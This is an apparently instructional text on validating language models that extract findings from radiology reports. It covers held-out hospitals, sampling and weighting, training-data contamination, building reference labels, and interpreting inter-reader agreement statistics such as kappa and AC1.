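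Once a prompt includes reports from an outside hospital, that hospital counts as a development hospital. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) tested language models on writing liver MRI reports, a different task from extraction, with 1,009 reports from an outside centre. The models scored best with a prompt that used the centre's own terminology and 25 of its reports as examples. Those scores are encouraging for a hospital willing to adapt its prompt in the same way, but they don't show what to expect without that work.

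A team that uses local examples should not score the model on them. *Is Open-Source There Yet?* (2024) compared language models on 500 public chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital and 540 private ones from Massachusetts General Hospital. The study randomly set aside 50 public and 40 private reports to supply examples and scored the models on the rest.

Sometimes the held-out reports expose a plain bug, like the "[#1]" markers that broke the output at one Japanese institution. The team should fix it, but report the frozen system's score first and the repaired system's score separately. The repaired system then needs to be tested at a new held-out hospital.

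### What makes a hospital a separate test

The number of hospitals in a study can overstate the strength of its evidence. Hospitals that share a report template, a group of radiologists or a dictation system (which may insert stock sentences) produce similar text, so a model that extracts findings accurately from one hospital's reports will probably do so for the others. The 14 hospitals in the embolism study by Fink and colleagues are an example.

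A standard formula gives a feel for the loss. If accuracy at each pair of *k* hospitals has correlation *r*, the average over them is as informative as an average over

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent hospitals. With 14 hospitals and a correlation of 0.5, that is 14 / 7.5, or about two. Nobody has measured *r* for radiology reports, so the number is only an illustration, but even moderate similarity uses up most of the apparent sample.

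Whether two hospitals share an owner is a poor guide to whether their reports are similar. The two Cleveland Clinic campuses belong to one organisation but produce their reports differently. In a comparison described in Diagnostic Imaging, Emory University's reports stood out because they were older and came from a larger group of radiologists. Speakers there suggested that a centre's lower scores often reflect more varied report structure, not weaker clinical skill.

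The people who make the labels can also link two hospitals. Munich has its own radiologists and archive, but the two senior radiologists who defined the Berlin templates also labelled the Munich reports for the test of template choice. Their shared understanding of when each template applies probably helped the system, and a Munich radiologist might have chosen different templates.

A study can include several hospitals without being able to compare them. Spaanderman and colleagues used reports from three countries, but most of their tasks each used reports from only one hospital, so poor results on a task could be due to either the task or the hospital.

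### One outside hospital

The simplest design is to develop a system at one hospital and test it at another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression* with Woollie, a family of models built on Meta's open Llama models. They trained it on report impressions from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, to judge whether a patient's cancer was progressing. The full New York set held 38,719 impressions from 3,402 patients with five types of cancer. For the outside test, they used 600 impressions from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one per patient, 200 each for lung, breast and prostate cancer.

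| Model | Measure | Memorial Sloan Kettering | UCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 33 billion parameters | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 33 billion parameters | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.78 |

AUROC is another name for the c-statistic. The larger model outperformed the smaller one in New York but not in San Francisco, so a team that had tested only in New York would have overestimated the benefit of the larger size.

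The table probably overstates how much the model's performance drops at a new hospital. Zhu and colleagues describe splitting the New York data into training and test sets by report, not by patient. The average patient had 11 reports, so the model had probably trained on other reports from many of its test patients, and follow-up reports often repeat earlier wording. The New York score also includes pancreatic cancer, which was the easiest type for the larger model and is absent from the UCSF set. The New York readers used five categories that the team later merged into two, while the UCSF readers chose between two from the start. Results from one outside hospital aren't enough to separate these causes.

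A model trained on real patient records can leak information about those patients, which makes it hard to share. To address this, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, first trained a "teacher" model on labelled imaging reports from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The teacher then labelled 217,642 imaging reports from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records without patient identities from another Boston hospital, and a "student" model was trained only on those reports.

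The team sent the finished student model to Memorial Sloan Kettering, which ran it on 24,472 of its own reports from 2,672 patients. The reports never left New York, so the developers could not adjust the model to them. The model extracted ten items, including the presence of cancer, its progression and its spread to particular organs, with an AUROC above 0.90 for every item at both centres. Kehl and colleagues had divided the Dana-Farber data by patient, and readers at both centres followed the same annotation rules, which largely removed labelling shift. The result is therefore good evidence that the model works on reports written at another centre about different patients.

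The study is weaker evidence about yes-or-no answers because the team calculated F1 using the cut-off that worked best on each test set, and a new hospital can't know its best cut-off without labelling some of its own reports. Both sites were also large academic cancer centres, so the result may not carry over to community hospitals.

Both studies took their New York reports from the same annotation project. Memorial Sloan Kettering was the development hospital for Woollie and the held-out hospital for Dana-Farber's student model, so whether a hospital is held out depends on the system being tested. Each study tested only one move from one hospital to another.

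### Leaving out each hospital in turn, and a final untouched hospital

With several hospitals, a team can develop the system on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has had its turn. Suppose it must choose between two prompts, with these invented F1 scores:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
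| Prompt 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With D left out, prompt 1 looks better on the other three hospitals, but it scores 0.80 at D. With A, B or C left out, prompt 2 looks better, and it scores 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively at the hospital left out. The four held-out scores average 0.88. If the team used all four hospitals to choose, it would pick prompt 2 and could report an average of 0.91. The 0.88 is a fairer guide to a fifth hospital, because the 0.91 comes from the same hospitals used to choose the prompt. The 0.80 is also a useful warning of what can happen at a hospital unlike those used in development.

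This design tests how the team chooses a prompt, not the prompt it ships. It also suits trained classifiers better than handwritten prompts, because the team can retrain a classifier from scratch without hospital D's reports, but a person who has read those reports can't forget them when rewriting the prompt. The team can avoid this problem by fixing a list of candidate prompts in advance and choosing among them by score, or by having a different person write the prompt in each round.

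A team can keep one hospital out of all development and use it to test the exact system that others will use. The team freezes the system, runs it once on that hospital's reports and publishes the result whatever it is. This catches mistakes made in the earlier rounds, but one hospital can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. A team with five hospitals would do well to rotate the test through four and keep the fifth for the end. The fourth hospital in the running example could then see both that variation and the result of one clean check.

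### Which reports to draw

The most natural sample is a consecutive one, which includes every eligible report from a given period. It keeps the hospital's real mix of patients and findings, so precision and F1 apply directly to that hospital. The period should be long enough to include many radiologists, as well as nights and weekends. The drawback is that the sample will contain few examples of rare findings. If 2% of reports state a pneumothorax, 500 consecutive reports will contain about ten.

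A balanced sample takes similar numbers from each group, as the UCSF test did for cancer types. Puttkammer and colleagues used one in Munich to check how well the system filled in its fields, with 9 to 25 reports for each of 70 X-ray and CT templates. The chest X-ray template accounted for about 23% of the X-ray and CT reports that the system structured across the archive, but at most 25 of the 1,070 reports in the sample. Trainees left 88.7% of fields unchanged, but that figure applies to a roughly even mix of templates, not to the mix in the archive. The team also drew the sample from the system's own output, which excluded reports for which the system had found no template, whereas a sample drawn from the archive can include them.

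An enriched sample deliberately includes more reports with a rare finding. The team often finds these reports with a keyword search, which will miss unusual wording. If the team tests only the reports it finds this way, the test will leave out the phrases the model is most likely to get wrong. So the team also needs to include a random sample of the reports the search didn't match, and to weight each group by the number of its reports in the archive divided by the number read.

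In this invented example, a search for pneumothorax covers an archive of 10,000 reports:

| | Search found | Search passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the archive | 400 | 9,600 |
| Reports read | 200 | 400 |
| Weight | 2 | 24 |
| Positive, and model marked positive | 95 | 3 |
| Positive, but model missed | 5 | 1 |
| Negative, but model marked positive | 10 | 4 |
| Negative, and model marked negative | 90 | 392 |

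Without weights, precision is 98 / 112 = 0.88, sensitivity is 98 / 104 = 0.94 and F1 is 0.91. With weights, the true positives become 95 × 2 + 3 × 24 = 262, the false positives 10 × 2 + 4 × 24 = 116 and the misses 5 × 2 + 1 × 24 = 34. Precision falls to 262 / 378 = 0.69, sensitivity to 262 / 296 = 0.89 and F1 to 0.78. The hospital would see the weighted figures if it ran the model on its whole archive.

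Reweighting corrects the mix of reports but makes some estimates depend heavily on a few of them. The model's single miss among the reports that the search did not return counts as 24 reports after weighting. If the model had caught it, weighted sensitivity would have been 0.97. Reading more of those reports would make the estimate more stable, and how many to read depends on how precise it must be to support the claim.

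### Public reports that the model may already have seen

Public collections can serve as outside hospitals, and they are ready to use and often come with labels. The main ones for chest X-rays are MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert Plus from Stanford and the Indiana University set. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) describes the Indiana set as dating from 2016 and containing 3,955 reports from two large hospital systems. If a model's training data included any text from one of these collections, the hospital that produced it was not held out, even if nobody on the validation team had read the reports. The model may have learned that hospital's phrasing, or even the published labels.

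Kehl and colleagues trained their student model on MIMIC-IV, so no MIMIC report can serve as an outside test for it. For general language models, outsiders usually can't tell whether the training data included a given report.

*CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for artificial chest X-rays, gives two reasons to think models are unlikely to have been trained on MIMIC-CXR. Users need credentials and a signed agreement to access the collection, which should keep out web crawlers, and general models would do better on medical images without extra training if they had seen it. The second reason concerns image generators and doesn't apply to language models, which already extract findings well from a prompt alone. The access rules also cover only the original files, not copies or excerpts that researchers have posted elsewhere.

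Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, looked for direct traces of memorisation. They cut 200 MIMIC radiology reports halfway through the findings section, asked models to continue them, and compared each continuation with the real text and with a random other report, which controlled for stock phrases that match by chance. Of the ten-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one), 6.3% matched the real text exactly for GPT-5.5 and 3.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model matched the control, and an open model, Nemotron-550B, matched neither text. The longest match was twelve tokens, which a common template could explain, and the samples for the two commercial models were small. Li and colleagues concluded that they could neither establish memorisation nor rule out exposure.

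Other methods of detecting contamination can also be unreliable. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four on models that answer questions about medical images. Two of the methods also flagged BLIP-2, an older non-medical model that could not plausibly have had the same exposure, so a positive result from either was weak evidence of contamination. A detection method therefore needs to be tested on a control model that can't have seen the data.

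A model that has seen a report may still not have seen the answers it is tested on. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors planted in MIMIC reports, argues that knowing the original report would not reveal which planted errors matter clinically. The argument is weaker for extraction, because labels for MIMIC-CXR are also public. The team added the Indiana reports as a further check. These come from other hospitals but are also public, so they help test generalisation more than they help rule out exposure.

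The better check is to run the same model on private reports. *From text to structured information securely with AI* (University of Bonn, 2025) summarises a study in the journal *Radiology* in which Sebastian Nowak and colleagues did this at Bonn. They compared 17 open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with four closed models from OpenAI. The public test used 3,927 English reports from Indiana, and the private data were 18,500 German chest X-ray reports from Bonn. The scores below are F1 averaged over findings, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, for models given no examples in the prompt and no extra training.

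| System | Indiana (public, English) | Bonn (private, German) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large (open) | 92.6 (88.2–96.0) | 91.6 (90.5–92.7) |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 92.4 (87.9–95.9) | not tested |
| Hand-written rules | 73.1 (65.1–79.7) | 74.8 (73.3–76.1) |

Mistral-Large scored one point lower on the Bonn reports, which it almost certainly had not seen, than on the Indiana reports. Language complicates the comparison, since *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models* (2024) found that results varied between languages. With the older Llama 2, agreement with the reference (a correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 on English chest X-ray reports and 0.66 on German ones. The difficulty of German and prior exposure to the Indiana reports should both have widened the gap, but it was only one point. Either both effects were small for this model or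 the Bonn reports were easier in some other way. The Indiana interval is also too wide to rule out a difference of a few points.

Nowak and colleagues also trained models on Bonn's reports, and training on 1,000 of them raised Mistral-Large's score to 94.3. This shows what a hospital gains by labelling its own reports, but Bonn was no longer a held-out hospital for the trained model.

The missing GPT-4o score matters because outsiders know least about the training data of closed models. The Bonn team did not send patient reports to outside servers, but *Is Open-Source There Yet?* used GPT-4 through a cloud service that met US health-privacy rules. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4's F1, pooled over all findings, was 0.975 on both the public Boston reports and the private ones from Massachusetts General. Exposure to public text seems to have added little for that model and those explicit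 labels. This may not hold for newer models with other training data, so a team should still base its main claim on private reports and use the public collections for development and for comparison with earlier systems.

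## Making the reference labels

Once a team has sampled its reports, people have to read them and record the answers the model should have given. Errors in these reference labels can lower the model's score, when a reader mislabels a finding the model got right, or raise it, when both make the same mistake. To limit such errors, the team writes a codebook and pilots it on reports from every hospital. Two readers then label each report independently, without seeing the model's output. The team adjudicates their disagreements and audits a sample of the finished labels.

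### Writing the codebook

The codebook needs an entry for every field, with a definition, the permitted values and examples of wording for each value. Part of an invented entry for pneumonia on chest X-rays might look like this:

| Wording in the report | Label for pneumonia | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Right lower lobe pneumonia" | present | Direct statement |
| "Pneumonia, unchanged" | present | A stable finding is still present |
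| "Opacity, atelectasis versus pneumonia" | uncertain | Every listed alternative is uncertain |
| "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" | uncertain | Doubt takes priority over negation |
| "Pneumonia is unlikely" | absent | Very low likelihood counts as absent |
| "Pneumonia has resolved" | absent | Only the current scan counts |
| "Patchy opacity at the left base" | not mentioned | No inference from appearance to cause |

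Careful radiologists could disagree about most of these lines. The rule for "unlikely" follows *Ran Score* (2026), in which six chest radiologists counted statements of very low likelihood as absent. Another team could reasonably choose "uncertain", as long as all its readers did the same. Without the rule against inference, the labels would partly reflect each reader's guesses about what the radiologist was thinking. Such rules are common for other kinds of medical records. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processing for the Identification of Crohn Disease–Related Variables*, specialists labelling Spanish hospital records could not answer "yes" to any question by inference.

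The codebook also has to define where one field ends and the next begins. In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on findings that a language model had extracted from chest X-ray reports in Munich. Their list of fields puts blunting of the costophrenic angle under pleural effusion, which settles part of the "stable blunting" problem. But one of their four values covers "ambiguous or borderline" findings, so a heart that is definitely slightly enlarged and a heart that may or may not be enlarged can get the same label. It is better to record doubt and severity in separate fields.

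A team can start its list of hedging phrases from the 42 common ones that Rabaey and colleagues collected with a language model for about one dollar. A list made this way needs checking by hand, because the model sometimes picked out words about severity or onset instead of doubt. The list must also be in the language of the reports. The prompt in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* gave examples such as "possibly" and "suspected" with their German translations.

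### The rule for uncertain wording

How you handle "uncertain" labels can change the results more than the choice of model. In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) ran the CheXbert labeller on the Stanford reports in CheXpert Plus. The last column of the table below adds the uncertain labels to the positive ones. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus.

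| Finding | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Positive plus uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,847 | 3,322 | 19,367 | 24,214 (5.0 times as many) |
| Consolidation | 13,702 | 31,452 | 26,627 | 40,329 (2.9 times) |
| Atelectasis | 33,851 | 727 | 34,401 | 68,252 (2.0 times) |
| Pneumothorax | 17,879 | 58,631 | 2,418 | 20,297 (1.1 times) |
| Pleural effusion | 89,267 | 36,290 | 7,614 | 96,881 (1.1 times) |

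Counting uncertain labels as positive gives about five times as many pneumonia cases as counting them as negative, but hardly changes the number of pleural effusion cases. Among the reports with any pneumonia label, 88% are positive if uncertain counts as positive, 18% if it counts as negative, and 59% if the team drops the uncertain reports. CheXbert makes mistakes, especially on uncertain wording, but they are unlikely to account for differences this large.

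The right rule for uncertain findings depends on how the labels will be used. A hospital looking for patients who need a follow-up scan would count "possible pneumonia" as positive, while a researcher assembling confirmed cases would not. Dropping uncertain reports, as *Ran Score* did, gives clean labels but removes the wording that is hardest to interpret. Readers should therefore record "uncertain" as its own value, and the team should merge it with another value only when scoring. Anyone who prefers a different rule can then recompute the scores, which would be impossible if the readers had to choose between yes and no.

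Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, show how much the rule for uncertain labels can change a published result. They compared a language model's labels for abdominal CT reports with the official labels in Merlin, a public collection. Kappa was 0.94 when they excluded uncertain labels, 0.43 when they counted them as negative and 0.10 when they treated positive, negative and uncertain as separate values. Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.33 when they counted uncertain labels as negative, which implies that the model had marked many findings positive where the official labels were uncertain. Merlin uses the same code for uncertain findings and findings with no label, so part of the disagreement is over findings that the reports don't mention.

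The prompt needs the same rules as the codebook, or the model will be marked wrong for following different ones. Li and colleagues had a radiologist reread 565 disease-sentence pairs from the Merlin reports, then added six rules to the prompt, covering hedges, stable findings, the scope of negations, surgery, resolved findings and omissions. With Claude Opus 4.7, kappa over the three values rose from 0.65 to 0.84. F1 without the uncertain cases rose only from 0.982 to 0.985, so nearly all the improvement was in deciding what counts as uncertain. The rules came from errors on the same 565 pairs, so the gain in kappa would probably be smaller on new reports.

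### Piloting it at every hospital

Nobody can foresee all the wording in an archive, so the team has to try the codebook on real reports before the main labelling starts. *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* describes a cycle of drafting the rules, labelling a pilot batch, discussing the differences and revising the rules. Twenty or thirty reports per hospital are usually enough to find the worst gaps, such as an undefined abbreviation that nobody outside the department understands.

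If pilot reports from a held-out hospital shape the codebook, that hospital is no longer held out. The team can avoid most of this problem by splitting the pilot into two stages. It first revises the codebook freely on reports from the development hospitals, then freezes the system. Next, the labelling team tries the codebook on a small batch of reports from each held-out hospital, keeps those reports out of the test set, and shares nothing it learns with the people who wrote the prompt. Adding "unch. = unchanged" to a glossary at this stage does little harm, because it only helps readers understand the text. Changing whether blunting counts as an effusion is more serious. If the team has to make such a change, it should report it and give the model's score under both the old and new rules.

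### Local readers, central readers and an overlap set

Readers from the hospital that produced the reports know its abbreviations and the stock sentences its dictation system inserts, but they may also apply their department's own idea of what is worth calling a finding. Li and colleagues had Chinese radiologists reread 554 chest CT scans from a public collection, CT-RATE, that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up through the diaphragm). Under their local reporting practice, the radiologists considered only 188 of the scans (34%) to show a reportable hernia. They judged images, not text, and no radiologists with other reporting habits reread the same scans, so errors in the original labels may explain some of the gap. Still, a gap that large makes it risky to assume that readers in two places use a word the same way.

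Central readers are a single group that labels the reports from all the hospitals. In *Ran Score*, the same six radiologists labelled 300 reports from the Boston hospital and 150 Chinese ones, so a change of readers cannot explain a difference in the model's scores between the two sets. But central readers can miss local conventions. Li and colleagues note that CT-RATE reports may use the term "mosaic attenuation pattern", while reports from a hospital in Anhui may describe patchy differences in lung density with air trapping. A central reader looking only for that term would mark the Anhui finding as not mentioned.

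The best compromise is for central readers to label every report and local readers to label an overlap set, such as 100 random reports from each hospital plus some with hedged wording. Neither group should see the other's labels. Suppose that on one hospital's overlap set the model's F1 for pleural effusion is 0.93 against the central labels and 0.84 against the local ones. Only the labels differ between the two comparisons, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from the readers. The team can then check the wording where the readers disagree and either correct a central misreading or document a real difference in local practice. The central labels are still the fairer basis for comparing hospitals, while the local labels show how useful the output will seem to the doctors there.

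F1 for fibrosis fell steeply at the Cleveland Clinic's Florida campus. Only one annotator labeled the reports there, so nobody could check how much of the fall came from that annotator's definition of fibrosis, and an overlap set would have helped with this.

### Two independent readers and adjudication

Each reader should receive the report and the codebook but not the model's output or the other reader's labels. The team keeps both original sets of labels after resolving disagreements, because it needs them to measure agreement. Double reading is expensive, so some teams do it for only part of the data. In the Spanish study of Crohn disease, two readers labelled 15 of the 100 records from each site, and the team treated low agreement as a possible sign of inadequate guidelines. Fifteen records can be enough to reveal a badly written rule, but they are too few to compare agreement between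 sites, because one disagreement changes a site's result by about seven percentage points.

When two readers disagree, they can discuss the case or let a third reader decide. *Ran Score* instead had six radiologists vote. A label needed at least four votes, and no one could overrule the result. This keeps a senior reader from imposing a personal habit, but a three-to-three split gives no majority, and without a discussion nobody finds out which rule was unclear.

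A team should also adjudicate some cases where the model agrees with the readers, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it. Suppose the model matches the readers on 940 of 1,000 labels, and an adjudicator reviews the other 60 and sides with the model on 15. Measured accuracy rises from 94.0% to 95.5%. If the model and the readers made the same mistake on 10 of the 940 matching labels, the true accuracy is 94.5%, but the adjudicator would never see those mistakes.

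Showing annotators the model's answers can still be useful once they have finished. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's output. An expert then reviewed a subset chosen mainly for disagreements, and in several cases the model had identified something the annotators had missed. For a fair validation, the team should add a random sample of the agreements to the review and hide from the adjudicator which answer came from the model.

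### A reference built from rules

Fink and colleagues used a less laborious method for their 2,923 embolism reports, taking the labels from a template that the 14 hospitals share. The reports date from October 2021 to March 2025, and the template has 14 fixed fields, which gives 40,922 entries. Radiologists could edit the text after filling in the template, so some entries no longer matched the text.

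A rule-based program accepted an entry if it exactly matched a permitted value and did not contradict other fields. It accepted 40,007 entries, about 98%, and these went straight into the reference. Of the rest, 146 were missing and 769 did not fit the template. Two senior radiologists, who could not see any language model's output, independently reviewed the 769 using the full reports. They agreed on 763 and settled the other six by consensus. They could assign a value to 647, and the other 122 stayed in the reference as invalid.

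Eight other radiologists, three of them board-certified and five in training, also labelled the reports by hand, choosing from the same fixed options. They provided a human baseline against which to compare the programs:

| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-10b, one of the two best standalone models | 0.98 | 99.5% |
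| GPT-4.1-mini, the other | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| Rules, with a language model for the entries they rejected (median) | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The combined method in the last row uses the program's answer for the 98% of entries that the program accepted. Those answers are also the reference labels, so the method is marked correct on all of these entries, even where the program was wrong. The language model affects only the remaining 2%. Comparing the method's 99.8% score with the radiologists' scores is unfair because the radiologists could be marked wrong on any entry.

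The standalone models did not have that guarantee, but the reference still favoured them, though less strongly. Their prompt listed the template's fields and permitted values, and the reference consisted mostly of text that already used those values. If a radiologist left "no perfusion deficit" in its field but described a small deficit elsewhere in the report, the program would accept the field, and a reader who noticed the description and answered "deficit" would be marked wrong. Systems that copy the field do well on such a reference, but the result does not show how they would do at a hospital where radiologists dictate free text.

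The pooled radiologists and Falcon3-10b had the same accuracy, so they made about the same number of errors, and their F1 scores must differ because those errors fell on different entries. The radiologists were transferring finished text into menus, so the F1 gap is a poor measure of how well they understand reports.

### What an audit with no errors can rule out

Fink and colleagues audited a random sample of 400 accepted entries. A program compared each entry with the label that one of the eight radiologists had recorded. All but one matched, and the mismatch was the radiologist's error, so the audit found no errors by the rule-based program.

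Zero errors in 400 does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random entries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three. For 400 entries it gives 3 / 400 = 0.75%, which Fink and colleagues report as their upper bound. A program with an error rate of 0.75% would pass an audit like this one about one time in 20. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team would have needed 3,000 entries without an error.

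The 0.75% bound covers only the entries that the audit could have drawn. Fink and colleagues limited the audit to reports in which the program had accepted every entry. Those reports contain about 35,000 entries, and 0.75% of them would be about 260 errors. The audit left out the 420 reports with at least one rejected entry, in which the program had accepted about 5,000 other entries. Hidden errors are most likely among these, because radiologists had departed from the template in those reports.

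The 400 entries were also spread over 14 fields. If the spread was even, each field had about 29 entries, and by the rule of three, the error rate in any one field could be as high as about 10%. If the program and the radiologist made the same mistake, it would have looked like a match. A stronger audit would sample from all the reports, take more entries from the fields that matter most, and have a new reader label every sampled entry from the text.

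### Correcting a model's answers instead of labelling from scratch

The eight embolism radiologists spent about 33 hours on reports with fixed fields, and free text is likely to take longer. Many teams try to save time by showing readers a model's answers and asking them to correct the errors. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong and the readers overlook 40 of those errors. The reference then contains those 40 errors, so the model's measured accuracy is 94% instead of 90%. A competing model that answered those 40 correctly would be marked wrong on all of them.

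Drexel and colleagues used this design to check the labels for their image model. Three trainee radiologists each read 200 reports alongside the answers of gpt-oss-120B and corrected any that did not match the report. The team drew 134 of the reports at random and chose 66 to cover rare findings. The corrected answers served as the reference for scoring the model's original answers. Its median F1 across the fields was 0.89 (range 0.71 to 0.99). Agreement among the trainees, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.95 for yes-or-no fields and 0.86 for fields with four values.

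Both results are probably too high. All three trainees started from the same proposal, so a field that nobody changed counted as a correct answer by the model and as agreement among the readers, whether they had checked it carefully or skimmed past it. The trainees clearly made corrections, but not equally. The model's F1 for lung fibrosis was 0.73 against one trainee's corrections and 0.94 against another's, although few reports mentioned fibrosis. In all 11 fields for diseases and injuries, its F1 was highest, or tied for highest, against the same trainee. That trainee may have interpreted the reports as the model did or may simply have changed less, and only labels made from scratch could show which. The design is reasonable for a quick check of training labels, but a validation needs a more independent reference.

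*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes an even lighter form of review. Seventeen radiologists saw a chest X-ray and the labels a language model had extracted from its report, but not the report. They chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree" for the whole set of labels, and comments were optional. They could therefore approve every label with one click, and if they chose "Agree Mostly" without commenting, there was no record of which label was wrong. Because they compared the labels with the image, their answers can't be used to check whether the model read the report correctly.

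The evidence on how strongly people anchor on a model's suggestions is mixed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 paid online workers marked themes in quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels and significantly raised the model's measured performance. They were also more confident than the other workers but no faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down. They did not fail attention checks more often, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

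Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, found that starting from a language model's draft had almost no effect on specialists' labels. Two pathologists labelled 893 cancer pathology reports with a draft and also labelled 196 of them without one. Kappa differed by 0.015 on average between the two conditions, with a median difference of zero. The same pathologists worked in both conditions, so their memory of one could have influenced the other. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, a study of marking personal details in pathology reports, found that automatic suggestions saved time with little difference in quality, but warned that a poorer tool could lower quality.

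The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Pathology reports usually state a tumour's stage or receptor status outright, and names are easy to recognise, so a specialist can see when a suggestion is wrong. Themes in a conversation are open to interpretation, so a plausible suggestion is hard to reject. In radiology reports, "No pneumothorax" is clear, but "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" is more open to interpretation. Anchoring is therefore most likely to distort the reference labels for hedged findings, which are already the weakest.

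For a test set at a held-out hospital, readers should label the reports from scratch. If that isn't feasible, the team should use the control from Chow and colleagues, in which readers label a random part of the reports without suggestions and the team publishes the model's score on that part next to its score on the rest. Using a different model to write the suggestions helps less than it may seem, because two language models can misread the same hedged wording in the same way.

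## Measuring how far readers agree, and what that says about the model

When two readers label the same reports independently, the team can count how often they agree. Their agreement is the main clue to the quality of the reference labels, because there is no more accurate set of answers to check them against. It also affects how to interpret the model's score. Some models score higher against the reference labels than the readers do against each other, although it seems unreasonable to expect a model to match labels on which two radiologists disagree.

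### The statistics

Percent agreement is the share of reports on which both readers gave the same answer. Some of that agreement comes from luck: two readers who each marked a random half of the reports positive would agree on about 50% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the version for two readers, works out chance from how often each reader says yes. If reader 1 marks a share *p1* of the reports positive and reader 2 a share *p2*, then

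*Pe* = *p1* × *p2* + (1 − *p1*) × (1 − *p2*).

Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two readers and calculates chance agreement from the pooled share of each answer. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing labels and lets the team treat "present" against "uncertain" as a smaller disagreement than "present" against "absent", which suits fields with four values. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes-or-no field, that term is *Pe* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of positive answers.

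Positive agreement leaves chance out and ignores the reports that both readers marked negative:

positive agreement = 2 × both positive / (2 × both positive + disagreements).

Positive agreement between two readers uses the F1 formula with the second reader in the model's place, so a team can compare it with the model's F1 on the same scale. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the negatives.

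### Ninety percent agreement on a rare finding

Suppose two readers label 1,000 reports for a common finding and for a rare one, and disagree on 100 reports each time.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers positive | 450 | 5 |
| Both readers negative | 450 | 895 |
| Only reader 1 positive | 50 | 50 |
| Only reader 2 positive | 50 | 50 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
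| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For the rare finding, each reader marks 55 of the 1,000 reports positive. Chance agreement is therefore 0.055² + 0.945² = 0.896, barely below the observed agreement of 0.900. If each reader had picked 55 reports at random, they would have about three in common, and these readers have five. Their labels are nearly useless for finding the patients who have the condition, despite the high percent agreement.

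AC1 is also high, even though the readers agree barely more often than they would by chance. Its chance term is 2 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.104, which gives (0.900 − 0.104) / 0.896 = 0.89. Two people who each answered yes at random 5.5% of the time would score 0.88. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be well above zero when readers answer independently, as long as both mostly say no.

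Statisticians disagree about which chance term is right, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance from all the ratings, as though readers had made every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a group whose members are nearly all alike. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) favors AC1 as more robust when one category dominates. For extraction, the right choice depends on how the labels will be used. If a hospital wants to find the few reports with a pneumothorax, a statistic is unsuitable if it stays high when readers cannot agree on which reports those are. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main statistic in advance, since a team that computes several can always report the most favorable one.

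A safer habit is to publish the four counts for every finding, because a reader can compute all these statistics from them.

Wang and colleagues provide real figures from two hospitals in Yunnan, China. Their task was finding errors in reports, such as "left" for "right" or an impression that contradicts the findings. This task has the same statistical problem, because few reports contain an error. Two senior radiologists checked every report independently and then resolved their disagreements.

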